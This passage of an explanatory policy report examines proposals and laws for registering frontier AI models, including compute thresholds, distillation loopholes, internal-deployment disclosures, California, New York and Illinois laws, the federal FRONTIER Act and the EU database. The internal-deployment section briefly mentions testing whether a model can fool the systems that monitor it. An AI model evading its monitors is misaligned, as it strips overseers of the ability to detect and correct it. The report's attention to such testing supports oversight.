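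An official could also use the hardware field to check the entry. Working at 40 percent of capacity, Heron's cluster would need about 87 days for the real training run and about 43 for the run as falsely reported. The entry does not record how long the run took, so the official would have to ask the cloud provider. The 2024 design mentions audits of AI labs only as something governments might add later.

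Test results are harder to verify. Officials could buy ordinary access to Heron and repeat some of Alder's tests, but Hadfield notes that testing through an API does not reveal which filters the company has added or whether it has since changed the model. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) argue that some claims about AI models need an in-depth audit, but they doubt that regulators would have the powers or staff to go beyond such testing.

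In a sample of trials covered by the American clinical trials registry, almost 55 percent had broken federal reporting rules. Late reports could bring fines of thousands of dollars a day, but officials avoided punishing anyone. That is discouraging for any registry that relies on fines. Because the clinical trials registry is public, however, the violations could be counted, and Science magazine reported them in 2020. If an AI registry were confidential, the same failure could continue for years without anyone outside the government being able to count the missing or late entries.

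However, Guha and colleagues cite earlier work by co-author Colleen Honigsberg, which suggests that hedge funds misreported less after they had to register. Developers might also keep better records if they knew an official could ask for them. If entries were public, more people could check them, including competitors, former employees and researchers who estimate compute.

Even with the confidential version, outsiders would know that a named company had accepted responsibility for a model, although they would have to look elsewhere for the address at which to sue it. They could also use the identifier to link accident reports. Guha and colleagues explain that an accident reporting system works only if people can tell when two reports concern the same product. If hospitals and newspapers all used Heron's registry number, researchers could put their reports together. This would work better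 if each version of a model had its own public number, which the 2024 design does not specify.

### Registration as a first step to heavier rules

McKernon and colleagues would keep licensing out of the registry, partly because safety testing is immature. They also argue that licensing would slow the release of models and provoke the companies, while a simple registry would give the civil service time to learn. Hadfield adds that governments don't need to settle whether AI is dangerous before registering it, since the information should help settle the question.

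Critics reply that registries do not stay simple. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, cites China, where the registry and safety reviews began as light requirements that applied after a product's release. Over time, officials started to withhold approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and ideology, and the registry became a licensing system.

Critics can find some support in the founding proposals. McKernon and colleagues deny that the registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but in the same passage they list rules it could make possible, including licensing, compulsory outside evaluations, audits and mandatory off-switches. Hadfield and colleagues had earlier called registration a foundational step towards licensing where policymakers wanted it, for instance for models that manage the power grid. A registry would make heavier rules easier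 to write, which its supporters count as a benefit. Whether this is also an objection depends mostly on what one thinks of those rules.

Even a plain registry has drawbacks. Guha and colleagues worry that demanding requirements would favour large companies and discourage the independent researchers who supply much of what the public knows about these models. In the R Street Institute's *Tracking AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, Adam Thierer argues that overly sweeping requirements for a federal database of AI threats would burden developers and might produce little useful information, so he would focus the database on critical incidents. High thresholds would address part of this concern, since few small teams train models on such a scale.

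The Chinese example is most relevant to the registered-models-only rule. Once businesses may use only registered models, an official who delays Alder's paperwork is in effect refusing it a licence. A legislature could prevent this by making registration take effect when a complete form arrives and allowing suspension only for false or missing information. It would then have to give up the emergency stop that Hadfield wants, or put it in a separate law with its own procedure. If officials did suspend Heron, the search page could show under the 2024 rules on access that its registration was no longer valid, but the public would have no right to see the evidence behind the decision.

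## Which models and training runs would have to be registered

Most proposals for frontier model registries use training compute to decide which models developers must register, and many don't require registration until a developer is about to release the model. Both choices leave out models that officials or the public might want to know about.

### Counting training compute

In symbols, the usual formula for a language model's training compute, C, is

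C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters active on each token and D is the number of training tokens. Suppose Birch, a fictional competitor of Alder, trains a model called Egret with 500 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is 10 percent below the usual American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so Birch files nothing. Birch then uses another 2 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, in which Egret attempts tasks such as coding problems and training reinforces whatever led to good answers. The total is now 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which exceeds the threshold if the law counts this later training. The FRONTIER Act, the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would count it, because its definition of a frontier model includes compute from fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial modifications by the developer.

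*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, says that when lawmakers first proposed compute thresholds, the standard view was that about 99 percent of training compute went into the initial run. By mid-2025, industry observers thought that later training took 10 to 20 percent, and many expected the share to grow. Later training accounts for 18 percent of Egret's training compute.

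Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's abilities. If Birch generated 100 practice problems for Egret and kept the best ten, it would have to count the compute for all 100, unless the data were publicly accessible. It could leave out compute used for safety tests and for exploratory research that only taught its staff how to train more efficiently.

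The guidelines also allow compute estimates to be off by 30 percent either way. Egret's initial run could have used anything from 6.3 × 10^25 to 1.17 × 10^26 FLOP, and that range is wider than the amount of compute used in the reinforcement learning that took Egret over the American threshold. The error hardly matters in the EU, because Egret is far above the 10^25 FLOP threshold for the strictest duties. If an American law allowed the same error, a developer close to the threshold would have some room to choose an estimate that fell below it.

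Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a training run may crash and restart from an earlier copy, so the law has to say whether the compute used for the lost work counts. If a model keeps learning after its release, the compute it uses to serve customers might count as training too. American states could answer these questions differently, and a developer might then have to register the same model in one state but not in another.

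### What training compute misses

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. McKernon and colleagues point out that a 2030 model could be far more capable than a 2027 model with the same size, data and compute. A fixed threshold might therefore miss a capable new model, even as it covers more and more models. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably exceed the EU threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold.

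A developer can also train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. Suppose Birch uses Egret to generate 10 trillion tokens of text, then trains Wren, a model with 50 billion parameters, on that text. By the formula, training Wren takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The European Commission does not count the compute used to train Egret, but it seems to count the compute used to generate the text, roughly another 10^25 FLOP. Wren would then be just over the EU threshold and far below the American one, even if it had gained much of Egret's ability.

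A model's abilities also depend on the compute it uses when it runs, after training. Many models now reason at length before they answer, and a user can have a model try the same problem many times or have hundreds of copies work together. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined threshold rules from the EU, the US and the UK and found that none imposes a duty based on this compute. Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that can make repeated attempts.

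*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests keeping the 10^26 threshold and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models whose later training lets them make good use of extra running time. This would be fairly simple to write into law. But nearly all frontier companies had adopted that kind of training by mid-2025, so the lower threshold would probably determine which of their models had to be registered.

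Narrow models could also escape registration. A model trained mostly on genetic sequences might help someone design a virus, even if it used only about a five-hundredth of Egret's compute. McKernon and colleagues would therefore require registration at 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on data about certain dangerous fields, or shown to make dangerous work in those fields easier. These fields include nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that can copy or improve itself. They would also register any model with at least 10^12 active parameters or 10^14 training tokens, whatever its compute. The FRONTIER Act would not cover the genetic model, however much compute it used, because the Act applies only to models trained on broad data and designed for general use.

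| Fictional model | FRONTIER Act (above 10^26) | EU threshold (above 10^25) | 2024 registry proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egret after its initial run (9 × 10^25 FLOP) | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Egret after reinforcement learning (1.1 × 10^26) | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Wren, distilled from Egret (1.3 × 10^25, counting the text Egret wrote) | Not covered | Covered | Not covered, unless it has a listed dangerous ability |
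| A genetic sequence model (2 × 10^23) | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

Despite these gaps, lawmakers use compute mainly because it lets them identify potentially dangerous models in advance, as *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) explains. A company budgets for compute before it starts training, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Ansari would keep thresholds as a first filter. They seem better suited to registration than to licensing, since registering a harmless model only requires some paperwork from its developer, while licensing it could delay its release.

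### A threshold that officials could only raise

The FRONTIER Act would let an Under Secretary of Commerce raise the compute threshold by regulation, but lowering it would require Congress to change the law. The Under Secretary would have to consider efficiency gains, although these are often a reason to lower the threshold. At least every two years, the department would have to decide whether an increase was warranted and publish its reasons online.

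One argument for this design is that a fixed threshold covers smaller and smaller companies as computing gets cheaper, and officials can relieve them by raising it. The restriction also stops an agency from extending its own reach without asking Congress. But the design assumes that a threshold will go wrong mostly by covering too many models. Distillation and heavier use of compute after training are reasons to doubt that. The European Commission has more freedom and can adjust its threshold, add other measures such as benchmark scores, or designate a particular model that the threshold misses.

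### Triggers based on ability

A law could instead require registration when a model can do certain dangerous things. This would directly target the abilities people worry about, and it could cover Egret, Wren and the genetic model.

EU law also considers a model's abilities, to correct for cases that its compute threshold misclassifies. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. A developer above the threshold can use benchmark results to argue that its model is less capable than the compute suggests. The developer has the burden of proof and cannot rely on safeguards it has added or plans to add. This approach is more accurate than using compute alone, but officials have to judge each case.

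A model's abilities work less well as the only trigger for registration. McKernon and colleagues would have preferred to use them, but in 2024 they judged the available tests inadequate. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous abilities are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. They also warn that companies would have a good reason not to look for dangerous abilities if they had to register only after finding one. Most registered models would then come from the companies that tested most carefully, and readers could not tell whether a missing model was safe or just untested.

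### Triggers based on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather base the trigger on the developer. They argue that AI companies change more slowly than their models do. Their sample clause covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. They compare AI with finance, where products change quickly and the law often regulates the bank, and contrast it with medicine, where a drug changes little after approval and the law regulates each drug.

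Some risks also have little to do with any particular model. A company might guard an important algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. A law that applies to the company can cover both. If the law covers only companies that spend above a high threshold, it spares start-ups and leaves officials with only a handful of companies to watch.

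One objection is that a company could divide its spending among subsidiaries to keep each below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators have long dealt with such tricks, which would be especially obvious in an industry with so few leading companies. The FRONTIER Act would add up the figures for affiliated companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more concerned that dangerous abilities could spread to cheap models made by small companies, and they admit they have no very good answer to this. They think leading developers would still need their own rules in that case.

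A legislature can combine the two kinds of trigger. For example, training one model above 10^26 FLOP could bring a company under rules that apply to everything it does. The FRONTIER Act's registration duty combines compute with tests of revenue and spending. The choice of trigger also affects what the public can learn. A law that registers companies produces a list of companies, which could show that Birch was registered without revealing that Egret existed.

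### Before training

Companies could be required to register a training run while they are still planning it. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes, as a first step, that companies notify the government in advance. Belfield argues that the burden would be small because only a few companies can carry out such runs, perhaps once or twice a year each, and they already plan them in detail. Auditors could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in data centres, since a chip that did not respond in time might be busy with an undeclared run. The government could stop undeclared runs and deny advanced chips to companies that did not cooperate.

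The EU already has a form of advance notice. The European Commission expects developers to estimate a model's total compute before the main training run begins. Once a developer knows that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP, it has at most two weeks to notify the Commission. In the notice, the developer gives its compute estimate to two significant figures and explains how it made the estimate.

Early notice gives officials time to prepare, but it cannot include test results, and the final compute may differ from the plan. Some of the models would never be released. Publishing a notice is also hardest at this stage, because it could reveal a company's next model to competitors long before release. A law could require the government to keep the notice confidential until the model's release and then publish it, which would at least let outsiders see when the government learned of the model.

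### During internal use

A company can use a model for its own research well before releasing it to customers. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose reports on models that do sensitive work inside AI companies, such as writing training code, generating training data or testing other models. Their definition includes models that customers can also use, because public release does not remove the risks of internal use.

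Charnock and colleagues would ask companies about a model's abilities, its uses, the safety measures around it, and who controls it. Some questions are quite specific, such as how long the model usually works without human direction, what share of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether staff have tested the model's ability to fool the systems that monitor it. A company could give high-level answers in public and share the sensitive details with regulators or trusted evaluators. For now, Charnock and colleagues let companies decide what to include in each version.

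It is also hard to say when a company should report. Internal models can change continuously through further training, so there may be no clear event, such as a release, to trigger a report. Charnock and colleagues propose a report whenever a company's internal use changes significantly, or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Fixed dates are easier to enforce. Reports on significant changes may be more informative, but they depend on companies noticing the changes, and companies might rush the reports if they had to file them often.

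California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both provide for quarterly summaries of the risks from companies' internal use of their models, and the FRONTIER Act would add a federal version. All three keep the summaries confidential. A quarterly summary can arrive weeks after a company has started using a model.

Outsiders can't easily check reports about internal models. Charnock and colleagues point to a recent exception, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment. The resulting report shows that outsiders can check internal models, at least when companies agree to it.

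### Before release

The 2024 proposal would require registration before release. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to publish a report on its own website before or at release. The report would cover the model's intended uses, any assessments of catastrophic risk, the results of those assessments, and outsiders' role in them. If the developer first supplied the model to customers under confidentiality for security reasons, it could send the report to the government and wait to publish it until an ordinary release.

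This report would give the public more information about a particular model than any other filing in the bill. But a developer could publish it on the day of release, leaving outsiders no time to object beforehand. Belfield's later stages would introduce licensing, under which regulators could withhold permission to release a model until they had seen independent tests. Outsiders would then have time to object if those tests were public.

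### When a changed model becomes a new one

Developers often change a model after they release it. GPT-3 began as a family of eight models that varied about a thousandfold in size, and by 2024 the name covered at least fifty models. A full filing for every change would be too much paperwork, but without any new filings the registry entry would soon be out of date.

A law can measure how big the change is, as the 2024 proposal does with its 20 percent rule. The European Commission also considers who makes the change. If Birch improves Egret, the Commission treats the result as the same model, however much Birch changes it, and Birch has to keep the model's documentation up to date. If another company modifies Egret, it normally takes on a developer's duties only when the modification uses more than a third as much compute as Egret's training did, or about 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission accepts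 that few modifications currently reach this level. A company that removed Egret's safeguards with a little fine-tuning would be far below it.

The law can also depend on the type of change. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a proposal by Hacker and Holweg that treats new standing instructions, document search and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial. Heavier fine-tuning, training on human feedback, and jailbreaking (getting around a model's safeguards) would count as substantial. This would cover the company that removed Egret's safeguards, although someone would still have to decide when fine-tuning stops being minor.

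The FRONTIER Act calls a modification substantial if it significantly changes how a developer deploys a model and makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples include releasing the weights and adding a feature. The definition is somewhat circular, since Birch would first have to judge whether a change needed assessing, using a process it had written into its own framework. It is also unclear whether retraining that made Egret more capable without changing its features would count as a change in deployment. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to write more precise criteria through notice and comment, so the public could at least argue for strict ones.

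*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) describes another approach, in which the FDA can approve a plan for future changes along with a medical device. The plan lists the changes the manufacturer expects to make and the tests the new version must pass. If the manufacturer follows the plan, it can retrain the device's software without a new submission. Birch could file a similar plan with Egret's entry, and if the plan were public, readers would know what changes to expect. But this requires a developer to predict what retraining will do, which is harder for a general-purpose model than for software that reads X-rays.

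Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company could report at regular intervals on major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in any of its systems. Between reports, it would disclose any decision likely to bring a large gain in ability or a serious risk, whether it called the result a new model or an update. This avoids arguments over what counts as a new model, but the company still has to judge which gains are large. A record that did not list individual versions would also be less useful for linking accident reports.

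## Registration in American laws and bills

For about a year, American companies had to tell the federal government about their largest training runs. The duty came from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. Since then California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers, and a bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, would create a federal list of those developers.

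### The federal reporting duty of 2023

Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require reports from any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences. A company had to describe its current and planned training, state who held the model's weights and how it protected them, and report the results of its safety tests. The owner of a very large computing cluster also had to report the cluster's location and total computing power.

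The order counted a cluster as very large if it could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second. At 40 percent of that capacity, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days. Alder, the fictional maker of Heron, rented a cluster with less than half the threshold capacity, so Alder would have had to report Heron, but nobody would have had to report the cluster.

The reports were only for the government because the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. When a company asks to keep information it files under that law confidential, officials can publish it only if the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence.

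In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation to make the reports quarterly. Each quarter, a company would say whether it had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquired a very large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. Officials would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The department expected the rule to affect at most 15 companies. The public could comment on the proposal, but only the government would have seen the companies' answers. The order ended before the department finished the rule.

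This duty applied at an earlier stage of development than the measures that followed. Neither California's law nor the FRONTIER Act requires developers to report training runs they are still planning. The duty was also easy to abolish because it depended on an executive order that the next president could revoke.

### What the states make developers file

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, does not require developers to register. Each developer decides for itself whether the law covers it, and no official keeps a list of those that decide it does. Any developer with a model trained using more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on its own website when it releases a new model or substantially changes an old one. The report gives the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Those developers with annual revenue above $500 million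 must also include their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report and publish a frontier AI framework.

Developers send other information to the state's Office of Emergency Services rather than publishing it. This includes the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use and reports of critical safety incidents, which are due within 15 days. The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. From 2027, the office must send the governor and legislature a yearly anonymised and combined report on these incidents. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

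New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, and legislators amended it in early 2026 to bring it close to the California statute. It takes effect in January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their frameworks, report safety incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and file a disclosure statement with that office identifying themselves and their owners. The disclosure requirement makes New York the state closest to having a registry. The public part of these filings seems to be a list of the companies that have filed. Fines for most violations can reach $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

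Illinois was the third state to pass a frontier AI safety bill. Its legislature passed SB 315 shortly before two members of Congress released their own draft in June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors group SB 315 with the California and New York laws as "closely related" statutes on frontier safety.

According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills with foreign rules, these laws resemble each other because the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that follow what the companies already do became law. This helps explain why so much of the required information is on company websites, where the big developers were already publishing.

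### Who would have to register under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, began as part of a long draft called the Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They introduced the part on frontier models as a stand-alone bill on July 23, 2026 (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

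The bill sorts companies into three tiers. A frontier developer is any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It becomes a large frontier developer if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates took in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large frontier developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. All frontier developers must publish reports on their models and tell the government about safety incidents. Large and very large developers must also register, publish a framework and pay for a yearly audit. Very large developers must also hire a government-licensed assessor, called an independent verification organization (IVO).

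A company has to pass both tests, so the revenue test matters even though $50 million is a small sum for a frontier lab. Suppose Birch, Alder's fictional competitor, raises $4 billion from investors, spends most of it on training, and sells almost nothing because it wants to perfect its model first. Birch would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would not have to register. It also would not have to publish a model report until it released a model, so until then the public might learn nothing from the bill about one of the best-funded labs in the country.

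California uses a single revenue test, so it can classify a company differently from the federal bill. A company with $600 million in yearly revenue that spent $900 million on AI over three years would count as large in California but not under the federal bill. A company with $100 million in yearly revenue and $2 billion in AI spending would count as large only under the federal bill.

### The disclosure statement

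Section 4(k) of the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would require large developers to register by filing a disclosure statement with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Starting a year after the bill became law, or 90 days after a company first qualified as large, the company could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current statement on file. The ban covers development, so a large developer would have to register even if it used its models only internally.

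The statement lists every name under which the company does business, the addresses of its headquarters and each American office, and three contact people, the first of whom answers the government's inquiries. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did at any time in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of at least 50 percent, presumably because securities law already requires holders of more than 5 percent to identify themselves.

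The company renews its statement every year, or sooner if the information changes materially or it transfers ownership of a frontier model. If Alder sold Heron to another company, Alder would have to renew at once, although neither the old statement nor the new one would mention Heron. Fees from the registered companies would cover the cost of running the registry.

A company that did not file, filed false information or paid late would owe $10,000 for each day. A full year of fines would total $3.65 million, less than half a percent of the $1 billion that every registered company must have spent on AI. The bill also sets a general penalty of up to $1 million a day for any violation of section 4, which includes the registration duty. The bill does not specify which penalty applies, but a court would probably choose the $10,000 fine. The attorney general could also ask a court to order the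 company to comply. The text does not appear to let the Under Secretary refuse a complete statement, so registration would fall well short of a licence, although a separate part of the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model in an emergency.

### What the public list would show

The Under Secretary would have to publish a list of the large developers that had filed. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* accurately calls this a "public registry of filed developers". It would not be a registry of models, because it would not show which models a company had built, how many, or with how much compute.

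Even the owners might not appear in the published list. The bill tells the Under Secretary to leave out the "contact information" when publishing it. A list of only company names would contain no contact information to leave out, so the drafters may have meant the addresses and owners to be public. But the wording also supports publishing only the company names, and the Under Secretary would have to choose between the two readings.

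Most of the list's value would depend on whether it named the companies' owners. Representative Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* that the bill targets only a "handful of companies", and anyone who follows the industry could already name nearly all of them. Few people could say who owns 5 percent of each private lab, or whether a foreign fund sold its stake two years ago. If the list left the owners out, a reader could still request the registration filings under FOIA, because the bill's explicit FOIA exemption covers the assessors' reports but not those filings. The company could object that it keeps its ownership private, and after *Argus Leader* that objection might well succeed.

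### The reports on company websites

Most of the information about models would come through section 4(d). Before or when it releases a new or substantially changed model, every frontier developer would have to publish a report on its own site. For Heron, a reader would find:

- the release date, and a way to contact Alder
- the languages Heron works in and the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses, and any restrictions on them
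- each assessment of catastrophic risk, with the results and the part outsiders played
- any other steps Alder took under its framework.

The bill forbids a developer from knowingly giving false information about any of these, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The developer may redact passages to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must describe and justify each redaction and send the Under Secretary a complete copy.

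The bill also calls for a machine-readable format, meaning a file that a computer program can sort into fields. A researcher could then build an unofficial registry by taking the names from the federal list, finding each company's site, and running a program that gathered the reports into one table every night. For released models from the biggest companies, that table would cover roughly the openness, testing and purpose fields of the registry that McKernon and colleagues designed in 2024. Their design would not have shown the public any of those fields.

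The table would lack details needed to compare models. Section 4(d) does not require the parameter count, training data, architecture, hardware or training compute, although compute determines whether a developer has to publish a report at all. Models would have no official identifiers, so two researchers might count versions differently. Models that a company kept for its own use would be missing. So would many models from frontier developers too small to register, unless the researcher already knew where to look.

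Nobody in government would necessarily hold a full set of the reports either. Alder must send the Under Secretary a copy of Heron's report if it redacts something, or if it releases Heron confidentially first. If it publishes the whole report, the bill does not require it to send a copy to anyone, so the government's file could lack the reports that were published in full. The bill also does not specify how long a report must stay online.

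Some of this would be easy to fix. The Under Secretary may set formats and procedures for the reports, and could use that power to require every company to use the same field names. The machine-readable rule needs rewording because it refers to "summaries" while the rest of the section describes a report, so a company might argue that only part of the report has to be machine-readable. Congress could go further by adding one sentence that requires developers to file each report with the Under Secretary, who would publish it under a permanent number. That would turn the list of companies into a registry of released models without making the companies write anything new. Requiring the missing technical figures would be a bigger step, because the companies treat several of them as secrets.

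### Reports that only officials would read

Trahan told an audience in September that the bill would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, "out in the open where the public can see it". The list and the model reports would be public, but the reports most likely to contain bad news would not.

A frontier developer would have to tell the Under Secretary about a critical safety incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one had happened. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would probably qualify as a loss of control if the models involved were above the compute threshold. Members of the public could also report incidents but could not read anyone else's reports. The Under Secretary would have to restrict incident reports and the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use to staff who needed them. State attorneys general could opt in to receive both. From 2028, Congress and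 the president would get a yearly report that combined the incidents and omitted the companies' names.

These filings might be slightly less protected from FOIA requests than the drafters intended. Laws passed since 2009 can keep records secret under Exemption 3 only if they specifically refer to that exemption, and the bill's confidentiality rule for incident reports does not. The Commerce Department could still rely on other exemptions, especially the one for commercial information, so requests would probably yield little.

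### Replacing the state laws

In return for these federal duties, states would lose the power to impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and assessments, and incident reporting. This preemption would explicitly cover registration requirements meant to reduce catastrophic risk, so no state could build a fuller registry for that purpose. States would keep their general laws, their rules for businesses that use AI, their protections for children, and control over what their own agencies buy. A state could therefore still publish a register of the AI systems its agencies use.

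The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause applies to laws already in force, but the sponsors reduce that doubt by saying in their summary that it is aimed at SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. The law firm DLA Piper had already concluded in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the similar clause in the June draft could displace all three.

Supporters say that a company should not have to satisfy fifty sets of rules for one model, and that a model sold nationwide is a natural subject for federal law. As long as the state laws resemble each other, a company can largely meet them with the same documents, so the burden today is probably modest. It would grow if the laws diverged, for example on what counts as a changed model. The federal bill is also stronger than California's law in several respects. It adds the list and the audits, and its fines accrue daily.

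Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, called the June draft the best federal attempt so far but said Congress should not pass it as written. It thought the bill would be an excellent first step if it had narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

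Critics can rightly point out that the clause protects every company that builds an AI model, while the federal duties apply only above 10^26 operations. Neither Wren, Birch's distilled model, nor a small model trained on genetic sequences would need a federal report, and under the bill no state could require one on catastrophic risk. Only Congress could close this gap, because officials could not lower the compute threshold. Franklin would answer that smaller companies are meant to be free of such paperwork. That is a fair reason to spare them federal duties, but a weaker reason to stop a state from covering a small model that could help someone make a weapon.

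The preemption clause takes effect on enactment, but the federal duties to register and publish a framework begin a year later. Unless courts interpret "new" in a way that leaves existing state laws in force, Californians could lose the right to a published framework for up to a year before the federal right replaces it.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the June draft would have ended preemption after three years. The July bill as introduced has no end date, although some coverage repeated the three-year figure. A deadline would have given Congress a reason to revisit the subject and allowed states to act if it didn't.

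### Support and status

The bill has six sponsors, three from each party, and has been before the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee since the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). OpenAI endorsed parts of it on September 15, including the mandatory outside audits. The company had never before supported a federal mandate of that kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, has cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party is doing on AI.

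Politicians with more power opposed any regulation. That same week, President Trump called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong president, while Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could regulate themselves. Roll Call reported that no AI safety bill had enough support to advance. Senators were working on rival proposals, including a programme to test advanced models at the Energy Department.

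After the Hugging Face break-in, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, pushed for new language on containing models and for a committee session in September to amend the bill (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). By the end of September, the only AI measure that Congress seemed at all likely to pass before the November elections concerned electricity costs, according to *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026).

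The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December 2026, and it seems not to have had a committee vote. It will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and its sponsors would then have to introduce it again.

| Duty | Recipient | Public part | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2023 executive order** (revoked): reports on training runs and clusters | Commerce Department | None | Up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both, for wilful refusal |
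| **SB 53:** frameworks and model reports | Public, on the company's site | Everything except redactions | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| **SB 53:** incident reports and internal-use summaries | California's Office of Emergency Services | None directly; the office reports combined incident data to the governor and legislature | Same |
| **RAISE Act** (from January 2027): frameworks, incident reports and disclosure statements | Company's site for frameworks; state financial services department for the rest | Frameworks and, it seems, a list of filers | For most duties, up to $1 million, then $3 million |
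| **FRONTIER Act** (not enacted): disclosure statements | Under Secretary of Commerce | List of large developers; perhaps their addresses and owners | $10,000 a day |
| **FRONTIER Act:** frameworks and model reports | Public, on the company's site; complete copy to the Under Secretary if redacted | Everything except redactions | Up to $1 million a day |
| **FRONTIER Act:** incident reports and internal-use summaries | Under Secretary; state attorneys general who opt in | None directly; Congress gets combined incident data | Up to $1 million a day |

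## The EU database of high-risk systems and other registers in use

The European Union has already legislated for a public database that will list AI products sold for sensitive purposes, such as hiring software. Developers of frontier models report separately, and mostly in private, to the European Commission. China, Britain and the Netherlands have had registers for several years, which provide some evidence of whether organisations fill them in.

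### What goes into the EU database

The EU's AI Act treats a system as high-risk if its maker intends it for one of the uses listed in Annex III. These include sorting job applications, scoring people's credit, marking exams, and some work in policing and border control. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider (the company responsible for it) must register itself and the system in the EU database. Springlex's *Article 49 Registration* (2024) reproduces the wording of this requirement. AI in regulated products such as medical devices can also be high-risk, but it does not go into the database.

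Under Annex VIII, the provider gives its name and contact details, the system's name and purpose, and a short description of the data the system uses and how it works. The provider also states whether the system is still on sale and in which EU countries, and uploads the instructions for use and a declaration that the system complies with the Act. If an outside body has certified the system, the provider adds the certificate. For most uses on the list, including hiring, the provider can assess compliance itself, so the declaration will often rest on the provider's own assessment. The instructions may be the most useful document, because they have to cover the system's accuracy and known risks.

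A public body, such as a city council, that wants to use a high-risk system has to register that use on a separate form, link to the provider's entry, and summarise its assessment of how the system could affect people's rights. It may not use a system that the provider hasn't registered. The 2024 registry design had a similar rule for business customers, but the EU rule applies only to public bodies. Private employers and banks don't register their use, so the database will not show which companies use a product.

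Article 71 of the EU AI Act requires most of this information to be public, easy to navigate and machine-readable. A journalist could download the entries and list every registered hiring tool on sale in Spain. A large company that fails to register a high-risk product can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Entries that only officials can read

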